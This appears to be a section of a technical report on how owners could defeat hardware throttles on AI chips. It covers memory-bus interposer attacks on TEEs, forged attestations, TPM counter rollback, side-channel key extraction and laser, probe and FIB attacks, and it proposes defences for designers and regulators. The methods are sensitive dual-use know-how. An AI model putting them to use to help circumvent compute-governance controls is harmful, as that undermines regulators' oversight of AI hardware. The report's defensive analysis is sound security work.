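| Attack | Equipment | Target | Listens or alters | Software control also needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2020) | $170,000 to buy | Intel SGX on PCs, DDR4 | Listens to addresses | Operating system and SGX driver | Private data from a spell checker and a data store |
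| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 and DDR5 | Alters | Administrator's control of the server | Ability to corrupt protected memory or restore old contents |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX on servers and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Alters | Administrator's control of the server | Full access to SGX memory and false attestations on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers, DDR4 | Listens | Operating system | An Intel attestation key |
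| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Listens | Modified operating-system kernel | An Intel attestation key and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Alters by dropping writes | Control of the server's software | Access to TDX memory and a false start-up record |

The need for software control would stop a burglar, but it hardly hinders an owner, who already administers the server.

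The BadRAM attack reached protected memory without an interposer. Every memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size when the computer starts. Researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham changed that report so that the module seemed larger than it was. The processor then had two addresses for the same memory cells, and the attacker could use the unprotected one to reach protected data. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at $10. Some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, and on those modules someone with administrator rights could carry out the attack entirely in software, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024).

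Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM got past them. Its interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the checks. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its creators (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). On Intel machines, this allowed the team to read and write any SGX memory (Keysight, 2025). KU Leuven, where much of the work took place, says the attack leaves no trace, so a firm that expects inspections could remove the interposer beforehand.

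WireTap and TEE.fail, by overlapping teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue, describe attacks that only record memory traffic, without altering it. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated second-hand analyser. The analyser could follow only one of at least sixteen memory channels, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They then recorded the traffic from Intel's own signing program, which repeatedly picked entries from a table according to successive pieces of its secret key. By matching ciphertexts to table entries, they recovered the key from a single signature.

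*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes on a prepared machine and WireTap under 45. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Both estimates for TEE.fail are short compared with how long an owner has the server.

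DDRop appeared in September 2026 and was the first attack to alter traffic on DDR5. DDR5's redesigned command format had blocked the redirection that Battering RAM used. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the new interposer instead makes the memory module discard chosen writes, so the old value stays in place and the processor later accepts it as current. On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a table controlling which memory a virtual machine can reach. The table kept entries they had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to protected memory. They also overwrote the record that a virtual machine uses to prove what software it started with. They showed two of their results, reading a victim's memory and switching the victim into debugging mode, only under TDX's default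 setting.

In these attacks, altering memory has been cheaper than tapping it. A tap has to capture and store signals at the speed of the memory, and TEE.fail managed this with old equipment only by slowing the memory down. An altering board has to act at the right moment but records very little, and DDRop's runs at full DDR5 speed. A regulator that refused reports from servers with slowed memory would therefore make tapping more expensive without affecting DDRop. These prices cover only parts, not the researchers' skill and time. But the DDRop team said it would publish its board designs, control firmware and attack code, which would spare later attackers much of the initial work.

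### How a stolen Intel key passed Nvidia's check

Nvidia's confidential computing extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host processor to the GPU. To check that their data is safe, a remote customer needs evidence about both. The GPU signs a statement that it is genuine and in its protected mode, and the host's TEE signs a statement that approved software is running. The customer relies on that software to use the same GPU that signed the first statement.

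Chuang and colleagues forged the host's attestation. All SGX and TDX attestations depend on a single Intel-signed program, which holds a key specific to the machine. With a key from one fully updated server, the researchers could sign any report, including reports about software that had never run inside a TEE. They took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX, accepted the combination. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's check while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

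The researchers did not extract an Nvidia key or change anything inside a GPU. Doing so would be much harder, because data-centre AI chips such as the H100 have their fast working memory inside the package, next to the processor die. There is no slot for an interposer, and an attacker would have to open the package to tap those connections. All six attacks in the table targeted the host's memory.

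Whether a stolen Intel key defeats a throttle depends on which chip does the metering. If the host's TEE runs the meter, an owner with the key can report any usage they like while the AI chips run at full speed. If the GPU runs its own meter, checks licences and signs its reports, a forged host report does not loosen the limit. The owner could still have a compliant GPU answer for an unthrottled one, as the researchers did with their borrowed attestation. To prevent this, the regulator could send each chip a new random number and require a signature that covers the number and that chip's identity. The regulator would also need a list of the chips that should respond.

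Stolen Intel keys are also less convenient to use at scale because, as Sakurai points out, Intel's certificate ties each key to the identity of the processor it came from. A thousand servers all reporting under one processor's identity would look suspicious to a regulator that kept records. To avoid this, the owner would have to extract a key from every server, making extraction a per-chip cost instead of a fixed one.

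### A usage count in outside storage

Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a meter also needs permanent storage. Many processors have no rewritable permanent storage of their own and use a flash chip on the circuit board instead. In *Hello Again* (November 2026), Werling, who also led the work on the Tesla, Prein and colleagues showed a weakness of this arrangement by attacking the trusted platform module (TPM), the component that limits guesses at a PC's PIN.

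In most modern PCs, the TPM is firmware inside the processor. It stores its state, including the number of wrong guesses so far, on the flash chip. The processor encrypts this state and protects it against changes, but an attacker can copy all of it and later put the old copy back. By default, the TPM allows 32 wrong guesses and then one more every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 69 days. An attacker who can reset the count by restoring an old copy avoids this wait.

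The researchers tried this simple restoration on nine computers. Seven detected it, while two AMD desktops accepted the old record and its old count. Four of the seven used flash chips with built-in monotonic counters. The processor raises the counter whenever it saves a new record, so an old record no longer matches. The flash chip signs its answers with a key shared with the processor.

Further work defeated the counters in two ways:

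- AMD's firmware asked the flash chip to raise the counter but did not read back the result. An interposer could block the request and report success, without any key.
- Flash chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, gave up the key that signs their answers when the researchers glitched their supply voltage. With the best settings this took about a second, and the interposer could then report any count.

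Intel's firmware read the counter back, but it derived the same signing key at every start. A single glitch on a Winbond chip therefore gave the researchers a key that kept working. The main component of their interposer was a microcontroller board that cost about $5.

In the tests, an automated set-up typed PINs and restored the old record at each restart. It made 4.14 guesses a minute on an AMD laptop, which would cover every four-digit PIN in 40 hours. On an Intel laptop, the team attacked the PIN that protects Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption. Windows adds no limit of its own there, and the rate rose to 34.1 guesses a minute. Trying all six-digit PINs would take 20 days at that rate, compared with 19 years under the normal limit. These times are worst-case calculations from runs of 236 guesses, in which the researchers had chosen the PIN themselves.

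A usage meter would be easier to cheat than a PIN limit, because the owner needs far fewer resets. In Petrie's example of six-day licences, about one reset a week would be enough. To prevent this, the AI chip would have to check every increase by sending the flash chip a new random number and getting back a signed reply with the counter's value. The flash chip would also have to keep its key secret, even under a glitch attack.

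Monotonic counters are supposed only to increase, but those in all the flash chips the team tested returned to zero after about 4.3 billion increases, because the industry standard does not specify what should happen at the maximum. Macronix, one of the makers, calculated that reaching the maximum would take about 680 years at the minimum interval between updates. The researchers did it in four to six weeks by sending valid requests directly to the chips.

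Keeping the count inside the processor avoids the exposed connection. Three Intel machines without counter-equipped flash detected the simple restoration, apparently because of an older counter inside the processor, and Werling and colleagues recommend that Intel return to it. They did not try more elaborate attacks on it, so its strength remains uncertain. An internal counter would also make repairs easier. When the flash chip in one of their laptops failed, they could not replace it because the processor would accept only the old chip's key, and the manufacturer offered only a new main board. A similar fault in a metered AI chip could disable a much more expensive machine.

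AMD has accepted that its firmware is at fault. It planned to fix most of the affected processors between November 2026 and February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Winbond was considering a change to its silicon but had not committed to one.

### Vendors' limits and the proposed remedies

Processor makers have responded differently to attacks on memory encryption. AMD gave BadRAM an official vulnerability number and rated its severity as medium. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel repeated on the same day, in *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks were outside the scope of its own protections. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that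 it could not fix the memory encryption with a processor update, so machines already sold will stay vulnerable.

This position suits cloud customers because their provider guards the building. Flashbots, which runs one of the blockchain services that the TEE.fail team attacked, replied that the team had used a laboratory copy and that Flashbots' own threat model did not need to change. But a throttle's main attacker is the hardware's owner, and the vendors' guarantees do not cover attacks by owners.

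One remedy is stronger encryption that changes with every write and detects when old data has been put back. Protecting a whole server this way would need new hardware, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining such encryption with large memories needs further research. A throttle has much less to protect, since a licence checker, its keys and its meter should fit easily into the 93.5 MB that SGX offered programs on PCs in 2019, and probably into memory on the chip itself. A designer could therefore give the throttle the older, stronger protection and leave the rest of the server's memory as it is. If the throttle used any outside memory, its code should also access the same addresses whatever the secret data is, because Lee and colleagues learnt what they wanted from addresses alone. Keys that never leave the chip can still leak through its power use.

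The other remedies are meant to establish that a machine is somewhere an attacker cannot reach. An ordinary attestation shows what software is running but not where. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to accept only processors on approved lists. The Proof of Cloud alliance keeps one such list, for which human witnesses confirm that each processor is in a particular company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that checking every processor this way does not scale.

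*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes cryptographically linking the TEE's attestation to a TPM that the cloud company has certified, so that evidence from a machine in someone's garage will not match. Sakurai's scheme needs no TPM. The organisation that runs the data centre signs the unique identity number of each processor it hosts, and a verifier checks that the number in the attestation has been signed. The organisation can withdraw a signature when it sells a machine. The scheme added about five milliseconds to each check on Intel processors. Intel has a similar system for its own TEEs, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers cloud companies signing keys that identify them.

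All of these schemes trust the host. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers inside the organisation. Both assumptions fail if the company that signs for the machines also wants to remove the throttle. *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes that a party with a reason to cheat should not host the machine that reports on it, and recommends a neutral third party such as a cloud provider.

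That could work for a throttle if the restricted firm rents its chips from a company that gains nothing by unlocking them. The regulator would issue licences only for chips that such a host had endorsed, which would exclude smuggled chips. It would not work for a firm that owns its data centre, unless an inspector endorsed the chips instead. It also would not work against the government of the country where the chips are. As the Ritual engineer points out, a government can secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate, and an endorsement signed by that company would remain valid.

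## Reading keys from power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can read a key through a side channel by recording the chip's power use or the electromagnetic field around it while the chip uses the key, then working out the key statistically. A small French security company extracted keys this way from two families of certified secure element, using equipment that cost about €10,000. In a throttle, the main key at risk is the one the chip uses to sign its attestations.

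### How power use depends on data

A wire in a digital circuit represents 1 or 0 by its voltage, and changing that voltage takes a small burst of current. Writing eight 1s onto wires that all held 0 therefore draws slightly more current than writing a single 1. Attackers usually predict power use from the number of 1s in a value, or from the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one.

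These differences are tiny compared with the chip's total power use. *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis* (2011) explains that the effect of a single transistor is not directly visible in measurements of a large device but still appears as a weak correlation. An attacker finds such correlations by comparing many recordings, called traces.

A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in a nearby loop of wire. An attacker can therefore record a chip's activity with a small coil and no electrical contact. A coil half a millimetre across mostly picks up signals from the circuits beneath it, whereas the supply current reflects the activity of the whole chip.

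### One byte of an AES key

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. In its 128-bit version the key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But the key consists of 16 bytes, and the cipher begins by handling each byte separately. It combines one byte of the input with one byte of the key, then looks up the result in a fixed, public table called the S-box:

s = S(p ⊕ k)

Here p is the input byte, k is the key byte, and ⊕ compares the two bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The attacker knows p and the table, so the only unknown is k, which has 256 possible values.

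Mooney (2025) works through an attack on this step in *Power Analysis Part V*, a university lecture. The attacker records 1,000 traces, each with a different known input. For each of the 256 guesses at k, they calculate s for every input and use it to predict whether the power should have been higher or lower. They compare these predictions with the measured power at each moment in the traces. The predictions from the right guess rise and fall with the measurements at the moment when the chip handles s, while the other 255 sets match only by chance.

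The S-box makes wrong guesses easier to reject. If the input byte is 0, a key byte of 82 leads to a table entry with no 1s in it, while a key byte of 83 leads to one with six, so two almost identical guesses give very different predictions of power use. Designers chose the S-box to protect AES against mathematical attacks, but it also helps an attacker who measures power use.

The attacker can use the same traces to guess each of the 16 key bytes separately, which reduces the search from 2¹²⁸ keys to 16 × 2⁸, or 4,096 guesses (*Leverage the Average*, 2022). On an unprotected chip the whole attack can take an afternoon. In *Power-Based Side-Channel Attack for AES Key Extraction on the ATMega328 Microcontroller* (2022), three such attacks on a small microcontroller recovered complete keys from averaged traces for 300, 400 and 600 inputs. Recording took about 30 minutes per 100 inputs, or one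 and a half to three hours per key.

### How many measurements an attack needs

The number of traces depends on the correlation ρ between the predicted and measured power, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A rule of thumb from the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, by Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007), is

n ≈ 28 / ρ²

where n is the number of traces. A correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 traces and a correlation of 0.01 about 280,000. A designer who makes the correlation ten times weaker therefore makes the attacker record a hundred times as many traces.

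The factor of 28 depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. With n traces, chance alone makes a measured correlation vary by about 1/√n, and the difference between two of them by about √(2/n). To be 99.99% sure that the right guess scores higher than a particular wrong one, ρ must be about 3.7 times √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 28/ρ². An attacker could use fewer traces by keeping the few best guesses for each byte and testing the combinations on a computer.

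Large chips are noisier, but the number of traces an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. *Introduction to Side-Channel Analysis* (Standaert, 2016) gives the example of a circuit that handles AES one byte at a time, from which an attacker can recover a key byte with 10 traces. If the circuit handles 32 bits at once, the other 24 bits act as noise, the correlation halves, and the attacker needs 40 traces. At 128 bits, the attacker needs 160. A designer who wants four times the security therefore has to build a circuit four times as large.

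An AI chip has far more unrelated activity than this. Extending Standaert's arithmetic, a million bits switching at once would raise the requirement from 10 traces to about 1.25 million, which an attacker who could record a thousand encryptions per second would collect in 21 minutes. An attacker who owns the chip could also cut the noise by leaving the rest of the chip idle or holding a coil over the circuit that uses the key. The estimate is rough, because the package and power supply of a real AI chip would also blur the signal, but designers should not rely on the chip's size to hide a key.

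Shielding can weaken the signal further. The IBM 4758, the security module that Anderson's group never managed to break physically, had solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the shielding sat inside the module's tamper-sensing membrane, so an attacker could not cut a slot in it to let signals out. An owner could remove shielding that lacked this protection.

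### Masking

Masking is the main defence built into the computation itself. The chip splits each secret value into random shares and calculates with those, so it never handles the whole secret. To hide a single bit b, for example, it can pick a random bit r and store r and b ⊕ r. Each of these is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so the power used to handle either one is unrelated to b, and an attacker has to combine measurements of both.

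Combining measurements also combines their noise, which is why each extra share multiplies the attacker's work. Suppose that one measurement reveals an amount of information I about one share, in bits. Standaert gives a result under which a single measurement of all d shares reveals the secret with a probability of at most about Iᵈ. The attacker therefore needs at least roughly

1 / Iᵈ

measurements. If I is 0.01, that means 100 measurements with no masking, 10,000 with two shares and a million with three. The designer's costs grow much more slowly, with the square of the number of shares. To multiply two secret values, the chip has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes four products with two shares and nine with three.

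Masking works only if the measurements are noisy. If the attacker can read each share almost perfectly, adding more shares does little to protect the secret. The shares must also leak independently. If a circuit briefly brings two of them together on the same wire, its power use may depend on the secret again. Standaert concludes that masking is hard to implement securely, and commercial designers have also made simpler mistakes with it.

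### Google's Titan key

NinjaLab, a company in Montpellier that tests secure elements, has attacked two widely used login tokens, small devices that users plug into a computer to prove who they are. Each token holds a private key and uses it to sign a message from the website, much as an AI chip would sign an attestation for a regulator.

Both tokens used a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip generates a fresh random number k, called a nonce, and calculates

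s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod N

where d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a public constant. Anyone who sees the signature knows r and s, and usually h. If they also learn k, they can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹ (k·s − h) mod N

One leaked nonce is therefore enough. An attacker who learns only part of each nonce can combine the information from many signatures.

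Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, used this second approach on Google's Titan Security Key, which contained a secure element from the chipmaker NXP. They could not load a known key into the Titan, so they bought programmable NXP smartcards for about €20 each. One of these used the same cryptographic software as the Titan, and they could choose its key to check whether a suspected leak was real. They recovered the card's key from 4,000 signatures and then a Titan key from 6,000.

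The researchers opened the Titan's chip package with acid so that they could place the coil close enough. They took more than four months to develop the attack and estimated that someone could repeat it in less than a day. In a talk of the same name, Roche, Lomne and colleagues (2021) said that recording took about six hours, processing another six and the final search half an hour.

### EUCLEAK

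In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) described a more serious flaw in secure elements from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. He extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a model in the most common family of login tokens.

The flaw was in the step that calculates k⁻¹. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on the starting numbers. Starting with 101 and 50 takes two divisions, while starting with 101 and 62 takes seven. In Infineon's version, how long each step took also varied with the values, and Roche could measure these differences from the chip's electromagnetic field.

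Infineon had tried to hide the nonce by multiplying it by a random number before the calculation, but this mask was only 32 bits long, according to Roche's slides on *EUCLEAK*. The timing revealed the masked nonce, and a computer can search the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit mask. Infineon remedied this by lengthening the mask to the size of the elliptic curve, which is 256 bits for the curve that login tokens use.

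The flaw had existed for about 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips and the affected software went through about 80 certification evaluations, most of them at the highest level of resistance to attack. Unlike Roche, the evaluators had access to the source code. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a secure element has no exploitable leak. Roche also observed the same leak in two newer Infineon products, including a TPM, but did not extract keys from them.

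| | Titan (2021) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the secure element | NXP | Infineon |
| Equipment | About €10,000 | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope that Roche considered unnecessary |
| Opening the device | Plastic case and chip package | Plastic case only |
| Time with the device | About 10 hours | A few minutes |
| Analysis afterwards | About 6 hours | About 24 hours, or under one with better software |
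| Development | More than four months | Two years, with long pauses |

The equipment cost about the same in both attacks. EUCLEAK needed much less time with the device because the leak was so clear, which nobody could have predicted from the chip's price or certificate. The main expense was skilled work. Roche first searched another part of the calculation without success, gave up on the project in the summer of 2023, and returned to it in early 2024. A firm could pay several such specialists to search at once. A hobbyist could afford most of the equipment but would probably have to wait for someone else to publish the flaw.

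The attack takes some skill to repeat, even after the flaw has been published. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group tried to reproduce EUCLEAK in two weeks. The team had no time to get a commercial probe, so they made one from thin coaxial cable, a drill bit and copper tube. They captured the signal and could make out the revealing details, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Kondziela expected the same equipment to work more easily on other chips, because the Infineon chip they attacked is among the hardest targets.

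Repairs can also be slow to reach users. Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own in May 2024, but users cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so tokens with the older version keep the flaw. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but as far as NinjaLab knew when it published the attack, the patch had not yet passed certification. A throttle's secure element would need a secure way to receive such updates, and a regulator would need a way to replace any keys an owner might already have extracted.

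All these experiments were on small chips, so they show more about a separate security module than about a key inside a GPU. The attacker also had a harder task than the owner of a throttled AI chip, who has no deadline. To copy someone's login token, a thief must take it, open it and return it before the victim notices.

### Whether a throttle has a secret to steal

The licence check uses only a public key, so side channels cannot help an owner forge a licence. However, because there is no secret to protect and protections slow the chip, developers may leave out those against both side channels and fault injection at this step. Lomne and Roche found that NXP's software used fewer protections when checking signatures than when making them. This is reasonable in a login token, but in a throttle the owner wants to glitch the signature check. A designer who reuses a standard cryptographic library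 should therefore make sure its glitch protections are active during that check.

Side channels can also help the owner time a glitch, whether or not the program handles a secret. Gaasedelen used them to time a glitch on the Xbox One.

Most proposed throttles do more than check licences, and the private key that signs attestations remains vulnerable to this kind of attack. Location checks also need a private key. O'Gara and colleagues propose that servers in known places send each chip a challenge and time its signed reply. An owner who extracted the key could load it onto another device in an approved country, which would answer the challenges while the real chip ran elsewhere. A regulator that renewed licences only for chips in approved places would then issue genuine licences to a smuggled chip. The attack could also expose the key that the processor shares with any outside flash chip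 holding the usage count.

Login services have a partial defence against copied keys. Each token counts its signatures and reports the count to the service, and a count no higher than the last one shows that two devices are using the same key. This works because the victim keeps using the original token. But the owner of a throttled chip would control both the original and the copy, and could synchronise their counts or use only the copy.

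A better defence may be to limit how often the chip signs. Once the researchers had made a small change to the software that sends it requests, the Titan could sign thousands of times without anyone touching it. An AI chip could instead sign only in response to requests signed by the regulator. With one request per six-day licence, as in Petrie's example, collecting 6,000 signatures would take about 99 years. The owner could try to glitch the check on these requests, but the glitch would have to work for every recorded signature. At five minutes per success, 6,000 signatures would take about three weeks. The limit would protect much less against a flaw like EUCLEAK, because Roche needed only a few recordings.

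## Opening the package: lasers, probes and circuit edits

An attacker who opens a chip's package can aim a laser at a few transistors, read data from the wires inside, or cut and rejoin those wires. Such attacks have defeated chips that manufacturers built to resist them. The equipment costs from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, and attackers can rent much of it by the hour. As of December 2026, nobody has published an attack of this kind on a leading-edge AI chip. The best evidence about those chips comes from engineers who use much the same tools to open modern processors and look for faults.

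### Reaching the silicon from behind

A die carries its transistors on its front face, under several layers of metal wiring. In a smartcard, the die is covered in epoxy, which attackers usually dissolve with acid in a step called decapsulation. Attackers used to work from the front, but by 2007, according to *Tamper Resistance*, smartcard chips typically had seven metal layers, which obstructed light. The back of the die is plain silicon, which infrared light passes through. If the chip's features are smaller than 65 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), attackers first grind or etch the back until the die is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and a mistake in doing so can ruin the chip.

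Large processors can be easier to reach than smartcards. Manufacturers usually mount them as flip chips, face down, so that the front connects directly to the package and the back faces the cooler. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that an attacker can read a flip chip with light without polishing it first, and therefore classes the attack as non-invasive. AI chips are also flip chips, so an owner can expose the back of the die by removing the cooler and any lid.

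| Technique | What the attacker gains | Price of equipment | Skill and chips used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser fault injection | An error at a chosen place and moment | About $500 to over $50,000 to buy (2025) | Careful preparation, which can ruin chips |
| Optical probing and photon emission | Data read through the silicon without contact | About $250,000 for a laboratory that also had a fault-injection laser (2026) | Trained operator; few chips if the package exposes the back |
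| Microprobing | Traffic on the chip's internal wires | $350 an hour for an electron microscope (2010) | Months of practice; many chips and needles |
| FIB circuit editing | A permanent change to the circuit | About $100 an hour to rent (2020) or $250,000 to buy used (2010) | Expert operator; some edits fail, and every chip needs its own |

### Laser faults

Light frees electric charge in silicon, so a pulse can make a transistor conduct when it should be off. In 2002 Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson, at Cambridge, reported causing errors this way with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. *SoK* puts the price of the flashgun at $30 second-hand, and that of laser equipment in 2025 at about $500 to more than $50,000. Harder targets can need more expensive equipment. A 2026 attack on a recent microcontroller used about $250,000 worth, according to Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided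 Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026).

A voltage glitch disturbs everything on the same supply, whereas a laser can change a single bit. *SoK* lists a success rate of nearly 100% for one laser experiment and 1.4% for one clock or voltage glitching experiment. The experiments used different targets, so the comparison is loose, but the difference matters for chips that repeat their checks. A second check greatly slows an attacker who relies on voltage glitches, but it adds little delay if each laser pulse works nearly every time and the attacker can also aim at that check.

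A laser can also change stored values directly. Some microcontrollers use a single storage cell to record whether they are locked, and attackers have unlocked them by flipping that cell with light. A throttle that stored "licensed" or "unlicensed" in one cell would have the same weakness.

An attacker could also target the meter. Early smartcards needed a separate programming voltage to update their stored counts, and cardholders found that sticky tape over one contact stopped a prepaid phone card from losing credit. Manufacturers moved the voltage source inside the chip, but a laser shot can destroy it there. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, acknowledges a similar risk for licence records kept in fuses, because an attacker might disable the high-voltage source that writes them. A throttle could use the old smartcard remedy, which is to record the use, check that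 the record has changed, and only then allow the computation.

Even one error can give away a signing key. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, chips often calculate a signature separately for each prime and combine the results. If a laser spoils only the half that uses q, an attacker who knows the message m and the faulty signature s can calculate

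p = gcd(sᵉ − m, N)

where e is a public number and gcd is the largest number that divides both values. Take a toy key with p = 5, q = 11, N = 55 and e = 3. The correct signature for the message 2 is 18. If a fault changes it to 8, then 8³ − 2 is 510, and the largest number that divides both 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. The defence is for the chip to verify each signature before releasing it. This takes little time, but it gives the attacker another check to disturb.

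### Reading data through the silicon

Transistors emit a few photons of infrared light when they switch. In 2008 Julie Ferrigno and Martin Hlavac used an expensive photon counter to read AES keys from an outdated microcontroller, but they doubted that the method would work on chips with features below 120 nm. A year later, Skorobogatov found that a detector sold to amateur astronomers was nearly ideal for detecting this light. With some refinement, it revealed the keys of a 130 nm chip with seven metal layers. Anderson had advised the manufacturer on that chip's defences in 2001, and *Tamper Resistance* concludes that designers can hardly block attacks that nobody has invented yet. An AI chip with a throttle would have the same problem, since its circuits cannot change after manufacture.

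Optical probing also uses a laser. The operator shines infrared light through the back of the die and measures the reflection, which varies slightly with the voltage on the transistor. Engineers developed the technique to find faults in new chips, and Sandia National Laboratories described a version in 1995. It requires no physical contact with the circuit, so the chip keeps working while the attacker reads it.

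The best-documented targets are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that buyers configure after manufacture by loading a file. Companies encrypt the file to protect their designs, and the FPGA holds the key. In 2017 Shahin Tajik, Heiko Lohrke and colleagues used optical probing against this encryption on the Kintex-7, a 28 nm FPGA from Xilinx, which is now part of AMD. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) describes the attack as successful but dependent on expensive equipment. That paper's own attack broke the encryption of the same family without a laser laboratory, by exploiting a design mistake to make the FPGA decrypt its own file. This was cheaper than attacking the silicon, as was also the case with bank security modules.

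Later work extended the optical attacks to a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA, which keeps a 256-bit key in a small battery-powered memory. In thermal laser stimulation, a laser heats one spot at a time, and the resulting change in current depends on the bit stored there. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) set out to read such keys automatically. The researchers could load random keys and see how the image changed, much as NinjaLab practised on smartcards before attacking the Titan. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) tried the technique with cheaper equipment. In 2025 *Chypnosis* combined a lowered supply voltage with laser imaging to read the registers of a 28 nm flip-chip FPGA, using a commercial microscope made for fault-finding.

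Laser images also weaken masking, which splits a secret into random shares. The usual security proofs assume that an attacker can observe only a limited number of wires at once. A laser image can capture a whole block of registers, including every share, so *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) questions this assumption. Extra shares therefore help much less against laser imaging than against power measurements.

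### Needles on internal wires

Microprobing is older and more direct. The attacker places a fine needle on a wire inside the chip and records the signal. The usual target is the bus, the set of wires that carries instructions and data between the processor and its memory. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a recording of one bus wire is enough to reconstruct an AES or RSA key if the chip does not mask the calculation. A needle can also inject a signal. Attackers have held one control wire at a fixed voltage to stop a processor from jumping between parts of its program, so that it stepped through its whole memory and put the contents on the bus.

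Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security company in California, carried out the best-known attack of this kind. In 2010 he announced that he had read the secrets from an Infineon security chip of a type used in TPMs, satellite television equipment and the Xbox 360. A mesh of fine wires covered the chip, and breaking them would disable it. Tarnovsky opened the package, mapped the mesh and bypassed it with a FIB, then placed needles on the bus. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that the data on the bus was unencrypted, but that the chip's software contained further traps.

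Tarnovsky's attack took six months according to CBS News, or about nine according to Wilson (2010) in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. He used up many chips and needles, and microscope time cost $350 an hour, so a hundred hours would have cost $35,000. According to a report reposted by Xakep (2010), he also had a FIB, which cost a quarter of a million dollars used. The report is weak evidence for the price, but a hobbyist could hardly have afforded to work this way.

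Tarnovsky spent most of the time learning how to do the attack. "Once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard," he told Wilson. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that few people had the skill, and that each attack affected only one computer. This is a reasonable defence for a PC, whose owner is usually the victim. It is weaker for a throttle, because an owner attacking thousands of identical chips can spread the effort of learning over all of them. Infineon's point that each attack affects only one machine still holds if every chip has its own key.

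Fuses are vulnerable too. An electron microscope shows which ones the manufacturer has blown if the chip is first treated with a suitable chemical stain. This destroys the chip, but an attestation key recovered from the fuses could still sign false reports in the chip's name. If a single blown fuse disables a factory test mode, an attacker may be able to bridge it with two needles and use that mode again. A designer should therefore not make the throttle depend on a single fuse.

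### Rewiring a finished chip

A focused ion beam removes material where it strikes the chip. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam deposits metal or insulation instead. It can cut one wire, connect another, or build a small pad for a probe needle. On a throttled chip, an owner could try to cut the wire that carries the "slow down" signal, or connect it permanently to the voltage that means "licensed". The owner would not need a stolen key to do this, and a software update would not undo the change.

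Chipmakers use the same method to test corrections before paying for a new set of manufacturing masks. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) advertises edits that take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and says a laboratory can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of chips. At those prices, one edit would cost much less than an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

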